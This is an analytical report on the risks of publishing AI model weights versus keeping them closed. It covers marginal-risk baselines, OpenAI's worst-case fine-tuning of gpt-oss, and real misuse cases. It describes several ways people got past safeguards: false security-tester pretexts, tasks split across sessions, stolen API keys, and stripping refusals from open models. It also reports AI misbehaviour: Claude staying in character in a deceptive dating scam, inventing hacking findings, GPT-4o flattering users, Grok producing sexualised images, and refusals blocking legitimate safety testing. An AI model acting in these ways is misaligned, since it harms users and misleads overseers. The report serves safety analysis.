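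The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls the gradual increase "risk creep". Its members are exposed to it because their policies refer to one another. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these explicitly or implicitly allowed comparison with competitors' models. OpenAI's, for instance, let the company relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

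These conditions are sensible but hard to meet. A company rarely knows how capable a rival's model is, and even more rarely knows what safeguards it has. If several companies adopt such a clause, the least careful developer can lower standards across the whole industry. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

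The claim that a second release adds nothing is also true only if attackers know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because models with different strengths can be more useful in combination. Some of the 300 attackers who could not use the first model might also be able to use the second, if it runs on cheaper hardware. Accidental harm, such as harm from bad medical advice, grows with the number of people who use a model, even if another model gives equally bad advice.

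### Fixed baselines, running totals and absolute limits

One response is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. In the example, a world without any of these models provides zero units of help. Both strong releases are part of a situation that provides 795 units, so neither developer can report an increase of zero over that baseline. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic has used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, before accounting for safeguards.

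The Forum warns that a fixed standard could hold careful developers back while others go ahead, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. A fixed baseline also shows how much has changed since 2023, not what one developer could still prevent. Even if the second developer keeps its model closed, the attackers still have their 795 units.

Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.ai, recommend light measures for open models well below the level of the best closed ones, and intensive testing and outside audits for any that exceed it. This concentrates effort on the releases that would add the most risk. But the baseline rises as the best closed models improve, so models that would have counted as highly dangerous a few years earlier come to qualify for light measures. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases can compound,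 and advise developers to review periodically whether the overall trend calls for a different threshold.

Another response is to keep a running total of added risk and stop releases before it exceeds a limit. With a limit of 200 units, the series of six small releases would end after the third, because the fourth would bring the total increase to 216. *Marginal risk is BS* mentions a related idea, a cap on how quickly a developer may increase risk, but its author had not seen anyone propose one. Any such scheme would need someone to track added risk across companies and countries. It would also reward speed, since the first developers to release would use up the limit and leave no room for later models, however useful.

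Developers can also set an absolute limit and refuse to publish any model above a certain level of danger, whatever others have published. This prevents a series of releases that each add a little risk from gradually exceeding the limit. But since nobody can measure absolute risk well, developers use capability thresholds instead, such as whether a model could guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. Once one developer has published a model above the limit, others who still observe it give up the benefits of publishing their own models while preventing much less harm than before.

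These approaches are compatible because a company and a government need to know different things. A company deciding about one model needs to know what its own decision would change, so the present world is the right baseline. Governments, or developers acting jointly, need to know whether all the releases together have become too dangerous, and only a fixed baseline or an absolute limit can answer that. A developer could report both figures with little effort. It should at least say which baseline it used, as *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends after finding that developers' policies are inconsistent about this.

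### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, its first since GPT-2. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion weights and fits on a single data-centre chip. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an absolute check, whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the danger level OpenAI calls "High", and a relative one, whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

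Developers had usually tested open models as released, often by counting how many harmful requests they refused. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that a determined attacker would modify the model first. To find the most that a skilled attacker could get out of the weights, they made their own modified versions, which no longer refused requests and were as capable in biology or hacking as OpenAI could make them. They assumed the attacker had expert knowledge of machine learning and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but lacked the means to train such a model from scratch.

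For comparison they used o3, a leading closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High" in both fields, and three Chinese open models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped with four additional tests. The modified versions of gpt-oss performed as follows:

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
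| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | No comparison |
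| Break-ins to simulated computer networks | Both 0% without hints | No comparison |

In biology, the modifications raised the scores considerably, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The modified model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. The modifications made almost no difference in hacking. The original model had not refused these tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or stopping too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level set. Someone searching code in private might accept that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would probably be noticed long before reaching that number.

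OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach "High" and that releasing it might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. It decided to publish the weights partly because of these findings.

Wallace and colleagues modified only their own model. Other open models could have scored higher with the same treatment, so the study probably overstates gpt-oss's lead over them, and with it the risk that the release added. The comparison with o3 understates the added risk if it is read as an estimate of marginal risk. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse harmful requests and was never available to the public, as an upper bound on what attackers might get from the closed model by evading its safeguards. In the invented example, this is like assuming that all 1,000 attackers get full help from the closed model, when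 perhaps only 100 do.

The study's hacking tests included no other open model, so they did not measure how much risk gpt-oss added beyond that of the open models hackers could already download. OpenAI relied instead on gpt-oss's low absolute scores, which was reasonable because the model could not complete a single simulated break-in without hints.

### Objections to OpenAI's baseline

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticised OpenAI's approach as "based on a moving target", tied to the company's internal rules and not subject to external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable open models without presenting comparable tests. If risk is measured relative to existing models, those models would become part of the baseline for the next release, however little their developers had tested them.

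METR (2025) reviewed the methods before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the model. Its main remaining concern was the absolute thresholds for "High" biological capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set these internally in advance, but did not reveal what they were or how it had chosen them. Outsiders could therefore see that the model had scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model was to the thresholds.

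METR also noted that the study left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, and cases where someone other than the attacker does the expensive retraining. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, which others could then misuse.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was more sympathetic in *OpenAI's gpt-oss is already old news*. He thought that combining an absolute threshold with a relative one was the right rule for a company that was going to publish weights, provided that a different result would have stopped the release. He also warned that under this rule, as irresponsible developers publish more capable models, everyone else may follow. He still found it reasonable to argue that matching an existing danger does not make matters much worse.

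Wallace and colleagues cautioned that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could gradually reach "High" or beyond without any one of them being a clear leap. If progress continued at a similar pace, they expected that even small open models might reach that level.

### Which judgements from 2024 have changed

The low estimate for automated flaw-finding is out of date, as Anthropic's Mythos model and the attack on Hugging Face show. Only a year before that attack, every model in the gpt-oss study had failed to break into a simulated network unaided. The 2024 estimate also assumed that better models would not favour attackers over defenders, which now looks less certain. Zhang reports that early polling of experts suggests attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term.

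Both cases involved closed models, so they show what AI can do but not what any open release has added. They still matter for open models, which have tended to reach the same abilities some months later. Because GLM-5.3 might have such abilities, Z.ai let selected security partners examine it before publishing the weights.

For biological weapons, the main change is that developers can rule out less. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which access to a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack. By July 2025 OpenAI was treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology and chemistry. In February 2026, Zhang reports, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Neither company had shown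 that a model had enabled an attack. "No evidence of added risk" was a fair summary when models did poorly on the relevant tests, but it is a much weaker argument for releasing a model that does well on them.

The 2024 finding on sexual images has held up because it was based on harm to actual victims rather than forecasts. Evidence on fraud, disinformation and other threats has developed unevenly, and each threat needs its own comparison with existing risk.

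Researchers still seldom measure marginal risk properly. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations fail to compare models systematically with a baseline. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which surveyed practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. It proposes that developers be required to show that a model is safe before each increase in openness, which would put the burden of proof on them instead of on those who fear the release.

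## What control over access stops and what it moves elsewhere

A company that keeps a model's weights to itself can choose its customers, monitor their requests and cut them off. This prevents some misuse, but it also leads some people to switch to another account or model, or to make their requests less conspicuous. The number of requests the company blocks is therefore a poor measure of how much harm it prevents.

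### The controls on a closed model

When someone signs up, the provider can check their phone number, their payment card and the country they seem to be connecting from. These checks reveal something about who the customer is but little about what they plan to do, and they don't help if the user has stolen someone else's access. Software that uses an API identifies itself with a key, a long password that programmers sometimes leave in published code by mistake. Anyone who finds the key can use the model at the owner's expense, and the provider's records will show the owner's name.

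Next, one filter checks the request and another checks the model's answer. These filters are usually smaller models, called classifiers, that the provider trains to recognise dangerous content. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its biology classifier had blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. However, a filter covers only the risks it was designed for. Anthropic designed this one to keep novices away from known biological weapons, so it mostly let through two projects on venoms and toxins that could have produced either medicines or poisons.

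The model itself may also refuse. It can consider the whole conversation, but it has no information about what happens outside it. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. In two weeks in April 2026, these personas chatted with at least 25,000 users, who had to pay to keep sending messages. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and neither the deception nor the charges were visible from inside a chat. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character.

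Monitoring can catch what a check on a single request misses. The provider stores requests and answers, and its software and staff look for patterns across conversations and accounts. This is how Anthropic connected about 70 seemingly independent news sites to one account, which it traced to a French advertising agency. But the provider cannot see what happens to an answer once it leaves the service. Some business customers also have agreements under which the provider keeps no record of their requests, usually to protect confidential data.

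If monitoring finds abuse, the provider can ban the account. It can also improve its filters or retrain the model, which protects against the same trick from any user. As a last resort, it can withdraw the model. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users excessively, and restored the previous version within days.

Outside testers still find ways past the safeguards of leading closed models. The Next Web reported this of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The provider of a closed model can at least fix such a gap after learning of it.

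### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation that was using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

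The attackers had built software that connected Claude to ordinary security-testing tools, most of them freely available, and gave it one technical task at a time. A person chose the target. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested code to exploit them. A person reviewed the results and decided whether to go ahead. In one example, Claude's work took one to four hours and the person's review took two to ten minutes. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and made the final decision about which data to take.

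Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the volume and speed of the requests. These reached several operations per second, far faster than a person could have directed them. The estimate measures the amount of work, and people still made the most important decisions. They also had to check Claude's results, because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work.

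Most of the controls failed. The attackers had obtained accounts and told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Each task looked legitimate on its own, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and sharing information with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for hacking and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

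Anthropic used the logs to reconstruct the campaign and end the group's use of those accounts, but only after several break-ins. Anthropic is the only source for most of what is known about the campaign. Its report left out technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other defenders could have used to check their own networks. The company included such traces for several cases it published in September 2026.

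### Where blocked users go

By then, according to Anthropic, every class of attacker it investigated was using similar methods, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of the group's setup.

Some attackers use a legitimate customer's access. In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, as well as companies that supply their software. The activist got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions. The attacks lasted a month and relied entirely on stolen API keys. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

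Other users have a plausible reason for asking. Anthropic observes that users who openly state malicious intent are often not very sophisticated, since more capable people can make their requests look harmless. Access controls are therefore better at stopping careless users than skilled ones.

Splitting up the work is another way to avoid attention. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for its rocket and missile programmes. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group hid the purpose of the software and spread the work over many sessions so that no single one revealed it. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

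Sometimes the separate requests that make up a harmful task look innocent even though the user has not tried to disguise them. A Russian procurement manager asked Claude for help with supplier searches, price requests and tender documents, all of which are normal office work. Together, these requests helped the manager look for ways to get European-made goods to Russia despite trade controls.

Users can also take a refused request to another provider. The chikungunya application came from a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developers had set it up to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts it found in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days and then changed the platform to send biology questions straight to more permissive models. OpenAI's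 *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already described a growing number of malicious users who combined several companies' models. One influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video generators.

Moving misuse to weaker models can still reduce harm. In another case from May 2026, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu viruses to mammals, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Anthropic's filters block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models provided mainly clerical help. The company is assessing its own safeguards, but its judgement is plausible because neither model can do expert-level biology.

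How much a control achieves depends on what blocked users do next. In the invented example of 1,000 attackers, 60% of those the closed model blocked turned to a free model that was 40% as useful, so blocking removed 76% of the help the blocked attackers would have got from the closed model. If the free model were 90% as useful, blocking would remove only 46%. Improvements in the alternatives can therefore make a provider's safeguards much less valuable, even if the safeguards work as well as before.

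Open models are among those alternatives. A China-based developer used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, with targets in Taiwan as the default scenario. The developer also ran a model on an internal network and connected the software to it. That model was very likely open, since the developer had its weights. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Google's researchers have also found that attackers use both commercial and open models.

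### Do logs deter attackers?

A provider that keeps records may deter some people from misusing its model. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* (June 2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe argued that this deterrent had been an important protection and had just disappeared.

An attacker using a closed model must keep obtaining accounts and get the model to cooperate. Even an attacker who manages both leaves a record of every request with the provider. If the provider later discovers the operation, defenders can learn the attacker's methods, goals and targets, which helps them recognise and block the next attack. Saxe called this "the cost of hiding in a panopticon" and believed that it had helped to limit attackers' use of AI agents.

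GLM-5.2, the open model that Hugging Face had used to investigate the attack on its systems, removed this drawback. Saxe described it as the first open model widely regarded as capable of long tasks on its own. An attacker could run it privately on eight data-centre chips "in a warehouse somewhere", and nobody else would have a log of its use. Saxe expected criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already do with malware and stolen passwords.

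Saxe was right that logs expose attackers. Anthropic's September report includes details that few intelligence services would want a foreign company to publish. It gives the online name of a Russian-speaking hacker, lists the group's malware, and identifies two members of a Chinese espionage operation as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

The evidence that logs deter attackers is weaker, because these people used Claude anyway. Anthropic links the Russian-speaking hacker to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known espionage group. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI to modify its malware automatically whenever a security product recognised it. A group like this has more to lose from exposure than most criminals do, so if logs were a strong deterrent, it should have stayed away. Using stolen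 or disposable access may have made the risk seem smaller, but Anthropic still worked out much of what the group was doing. Attackers who did stay away would not appear in the logs, though, so cases like this cannot show how many there were.

Criminals also seem to have preferred closed models for some time. Google Threat Intelligence Group found in its February 2026 threat tracker that underground services sold as independent AI models actually ran on commercial APIs. Open models were weaker then, four months before Saxe's essay. Lawfare was more cautious about the open models of mid-2026. It thought they could speed up expert attackers' work but could not yet run a fully automated campaign on request.

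If more attackers do move to their own computers, investigators will have to find them in other ways. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first case in which the group believed criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. Google did not think they had used its own model, Gemini, so Gemini's logs were no help. It inferred the use of AI from the code, which had textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reported that in November Google's researchers found an automated attack system, along with data stolen from victims, on a server that its operator had left exposed. They might not have found it if the operator had been more careful.

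### Why counts of incidents mislead

Almost all detailed reports of AI misuse come from companies that look for it in their own records. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share it rated medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56%. These figures don't show whether dangerous users became more common or Anthropic got better at finding them.

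The number of published cases is the product of three quantities:

published cases = actual cases × share detected × share published

An open model could be misused more often than a closed one and still have fewer publicly known cases. To take invented numbers, suppose people misuse a closed model 1,000 times, and its provider detects 30% of the cases and publishes a tenth of those. The public hears of 30 cases. If people misuse an open model 5,000 times, but police and security firms trace only 1% of the cases to the model and publish half of those, the public hears of 25.

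The same problem affects comparisons between closed models. A company that monitors its users carefully and publishes what it finds can appear to have worse misuse than one that does neither. Anthropic describes only selected cases, so they cannot show whether open models are safer.

### Stolen and leaked weights

All the controls outside the model depend on the developer keeping control of the weights. Meta lost that control in early 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for access, and about a week after the announcement someone posted a link to them on the forum 4chan. Meta tried to have copies taken down, but too many people already had them. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. In July 2023, Meta itself published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2.

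Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an employee of a customer with early access posted a compressed copy of a Mistral model online. In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders, and each additional holder was another possible source of a leak.

A leak makes a closed model open, but a secret theft gives the model only to the thief. Defenders and researchers gain nothing from the theft, and the developer may not know that it should warn them.

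In 2024 the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways in which someone could steal a model's weights, from bribing or threatening employees to tampering with hardware. It set out five levels of security. The highest should withstand theft attempts that the most capable states treat as a top priority. RAND concluded that no company could reach that level soon, and that reaching it would require government help.

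RAND's recommendations included keeping fewer copies of a model's weights, limiting how many people have access to them and preparing for employees who turn against the company. Anthropic announced some similar measures in May 2025. It required a second person to approve access to the weights and limited how quickly data could leave the computers that hold them.

The speed limit works because weights take up a lot of space. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights occupies 2 terabytes. If a thief can send out only one megabyte per second without raising an alarm, copying the model takes about 23 days. This gives the company time to notice, although compressing each weight to half a byte would cut the time to about six days. The limit does not stop someone who carries a storage device out of the building. Anthropic did not claim that its measures would stop the most sophisticated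 attackers.

The thieves in Anthropic's 2026 report stole access to models but did not obtain any weights. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The attacker stole API keys from one company that used Claude, but never got into the unreleased model or Anthropic's own systems. That failure is somewhat reassuring, but a criminal looking for access is a much weaker opponent than the states RAND had in mind.

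### Surveillance and wrongful refusals

To find misuse, a provider has to look at what people do with its model, and most of them are doing nothing wrong. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It also says that scientists using Claude have accidentally disclosed secrets, and that it shares information with governments. This may help prevent an attack, but it gives a private company access to the confidential work of people who never agreed to an investigation. A hospital or a foreign ministry could reasonably prefer to run an open model on its own computers.

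Controls also block legitimate requests. Harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate filter will block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests but also blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. It stops 950 harmful requests and almost 10,000 harmless ones, so about 91% of the requests it blocks are harmless. A stricter filter would catch a few of the remaining 50 harmful requests, but would probably block thousands more harmless ones.

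People who work on security and safety are especially likely to run into these filters, as Hugging Face did during its investigation. The Next Web reports that the safety nonprofit SaferAI could not finish a test comparing the hacking abilities of Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.2 because Claude refused so often. GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks. Saxe considers restrictions on defenders a serious mistake. He argues that they need the best models quickly to repair old weaknesses, even if some attackers also get access.

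Anthropic's answer for biology is to offer the most powerful abilities only to verified users, and to keep enough data to notice misuse. It concludes from its toxin cases that a classifier cannot reliably detect a user's intent, so the provider also needs to know who the user is. Verification would let legitimate laboratories do more, but it would favour people at recognised institutions over independent researchers and those in countries the company does not serve. The bird flu researcher appeared to work at a credible institution, but verifying that would not have settled whether the experiments were a good idea.

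### Grok and the provider's own choices

Control over access prevents misuse only if the provider uses it. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X, which xAI also owns. In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok often complied and posted the edited pictures, some of which were of children, where anyone could see them, including the women pictured.

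The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted. From this sample, it estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not examine the users' instructions, so the total also includes images of people who do not exist. Users needed only a phone and no technical skill to make the images.

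xAI could have prevented much of this. It ran the model on its own computers and could filter both the requests and the images. On 9 January 2026 it restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, and a few days later X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation into X. Journalists found that the separate Grok app still produced such images after the announcement.

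The case supports part of the argument for closed models, because one company could change the service for everyone and governments knew whom to hold responsible. But this control protected nobody for almost two weeks. Srikumar and colleagues had warned in 2024 that a closed model can centralise control while limiting what outsiders can see. Researchers could count Grok's images because, unusually, it posted them in public. If it had sent them privately to the people who asked, xAI might have been the only one to know how many there were.

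## What publishing the weights takes away

xAI was slow to stop Grok from undressing people in photographs, but once it acted, the change applied to everyone who used the service. A developer that has published a model's weights can make such a change only to its own copy.

Kapoor and colleagues name five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones: broader access, greater customisation, local use, no way to recall released weights, and weak monitoring. Each disables certain safeguards. Most are also reasons why people choose open models, so it is hard to remove the risk and keep the benefit.

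### How each property disables safeguards

Anyone can obtain published weights, so the developer loses the checks that a closed provider can make when someone signs up. The developer can still ask people to accept conditions before downloading, but one person who ignores them can share the files with everyone else, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

Users can customise an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, compressing it, removing parts of it or merging it with another. The weights hold the model's trained refusals along with everything else it has learned, so users can change the refusals too. When customers fine-tune a closed model, the provider can at least inspect their examples first.

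When a model is used locally, it runs on the user's own computers and requests never reach the developer. Filters on requests and answers only work if someone runs them between the user and the model. Alibaba and IBM publish filter models that others can use alongside the companies' main models, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users with access to the weights can easily disable such filters.

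Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, even if the model proves dangerous. Deleting the download page stops some new downloads, but existing copies keep working. Users can also choose not to install any patches the developer releases.

After publishing the weights, the developer normally does not see what people do with the model, so it misses both abuse and faults that appear only in everyday use.

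### Which safeguards survive publication

| Safeguard | After publication | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Mostly survives | The model never learned the material, though a user can try to teach it |
| Trained refusals | Survive only if the user cooperates | Users can remove them by changing the weights |
| Filters on requests and answers | Survive only if the user cooperates | Whoever runs the model has to install them and leave them on |
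| Patches | Survive only if the user cooperates | Users have to install the new version |
| Watermarks | Survive only if the user cooperates | Users can switch some off, and ordinary modifications can erase others |
| Monitoring | Vanishes | The developer no longer sees the requests |
| Account bans | Vanish | Nobody needs an account to run the model |
| Withdrawal | Vanishes | The developer cannot delete other people's copies |

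The safeguards that depend on cooperation are still useful, because most users want a safe product. A bank that uses an open model for customer service has good reason to keep the refusals, install a filter and download patches. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it warned that some companies would need to add safeguards to match the protection in its own products. A fraudster will not add them, so the safeguards that remain after publication do more to prevent accidents and casual misuse than to stop determined attackers.

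Filtering the training data is the main exception. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities, calls it the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. OpenAI used filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful material from gpt-oss's training data, in particular hazardous knowledge about biology.

Filtering has limits, though. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that had learned nothing about biological threats in training could still answer questions about them when given a suitable textbook or scientific paper. It is also unclear how well filtering works in fields such as hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Not all developers report using it, either. Of the ten most-downloaded language model families that Casper and colleagues examined from 2025, six had documentation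 that mentioned selecting data for safety. The developers of the other four may have done so without reporting it.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that helps people identify a model or the content it produced. Some software adds the pattern while the model generates text, and anyone who runs the model can turn that software off. Developers can instead build a watermark into the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that compressing, fine-tuning or merging a model can make current watermarks undetectable. People do these things for ordinary reasons, so a watermark can disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

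### The GPT-4o update and gpt-oss-120b

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show how much difference it makes to be able to withdraw a model. The company rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April and soon had to withdraw it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's automated tests of the update had generally looked good, and that a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. Over the next two days, the company monitored how people used it and saw that something was wrong. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider gives a model, which quickly reduced the problem.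 On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August. People were soon downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI had discovered a similar fault in that model, it could have issued a warning and a corrected version, but it could not have changed the system prompts in other companies' products or replaced the copies they were running. It might also have taken longer to notice the fault, since it would not have seen most of the conversations. OpenAI acknowledged at the release that it could not add safeguards or revoke access if attackers modified the model.

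The contrast is about what OpenAI could do about a fault, not how dangerous either model was. A provider's ability to change a closed model can also hurt customers, because every customer gets the change, including those whose products worked better with the old version. Kapoor and colleagues note that closed developers regularly retire models, which prevents scientists from repeating earlier experiments. Someone who has downloaded an open model can keep using the same version for as long as they like.

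OpenAI's tests missed the problem with GPT-4o, and the company found it only because real users had the model while OpenAI still controlled it. A developer that publishes weights immediately gives up control before real users can reveal such problems, which is one argument for offering a model through an API first.

### Altered copies

Removing trained refusals is cheap. Casper and colleagues observe that undoing a model's safeguards may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even if the developer has trained the model to withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

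*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 altered models with unsafe requests, such as for election disinformation and criminal instructions. The altered models complied with 80.0% of these requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Smaller altered models sometimes complied as often as much larger ones, but they were not necessarily as useful to a criminal, because a model can comply and still give bad advice.

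Most people who want an altered model don't have to make one. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 Hugging Face repositories (pages that hold the files of a model or dataset) connected with removing safeguards, created between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 contained original altered models and 8,164 contained compressed copies, which need less memory. The rest contained merged models or datasets.

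Altering a model required some knowledge of how it works internally until late 2025, when software that automates the work appeared. The number of new originals then rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

Other counts differ. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported more than 6,500 in July 2026, but counted only models tagged as lacking safeguards. 10a Labs used an AI model to classify repositories and did not measure how often it was wrong. None of these figures is exact, but it is safe to say that there are thousands of altered models.

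Many people who use models with their refusals removed probably have no criminal purpose. They may be writing violent fiction, testing their own company's security, or objecting to a developer deciding what they can ask. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the programs that remove refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the result is simply "an answering machine". 10a Labs examined 1,643 software projects that used or recommended altered models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, such as those meant for fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. These are counts of projects, so they don't show how many people used the projects or whether anyone was harmed.

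### Accidents after release

People can also weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been relatively safe. This may be because ordinary training examples, such as customer-service chats, reward the model for answering and rarely show it refusing, so it gradually refuses less.

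Fine-tuning a model for one task can also make it harmful in others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the first *International AI Safety Report*, describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. The researchers chose the bad code deliberately, but a company might unknowingly train a model on its own flawed code. The company would probably check whether the model had become better at programming, but not whether it had started to give dangerous medical advice.

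Closed models that customers can fine-tune have some of the same problems, but the provider can test a fine-tuned model before letting anyone use it. Nobody has to test a modified open model.

A developer's fix can also fail to reach products built on the model. Suppose one person fine-tuned the old version for legal work, another compressed the result, and a software company installed it in its product. When the developer publishes a fix, each of them has to repeat their step with the new version. If 60% of the people at each step do so, the fix reaches only about 22% of the products.

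Such chains are fairly common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads from Hugging Face were of models that had been modified at least twice. Each modification can introduce a mistake or a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). Casper and colleagues warn that long chains make it easier for a single participant to introduce either, and harder to establish who is accountable.

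If the legal software then gives a client disastrous advice, the fault might lie with the original training, the fine-tuning, the compression or the way the company used the model. The people involved may live in different countries and know each other only by usernames. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear who should be accountable even when someone modifies an open model for a harmful purpose. Accountability can be just as unclear in a case like this one, where everyone meant well.

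### What publication adds to safety

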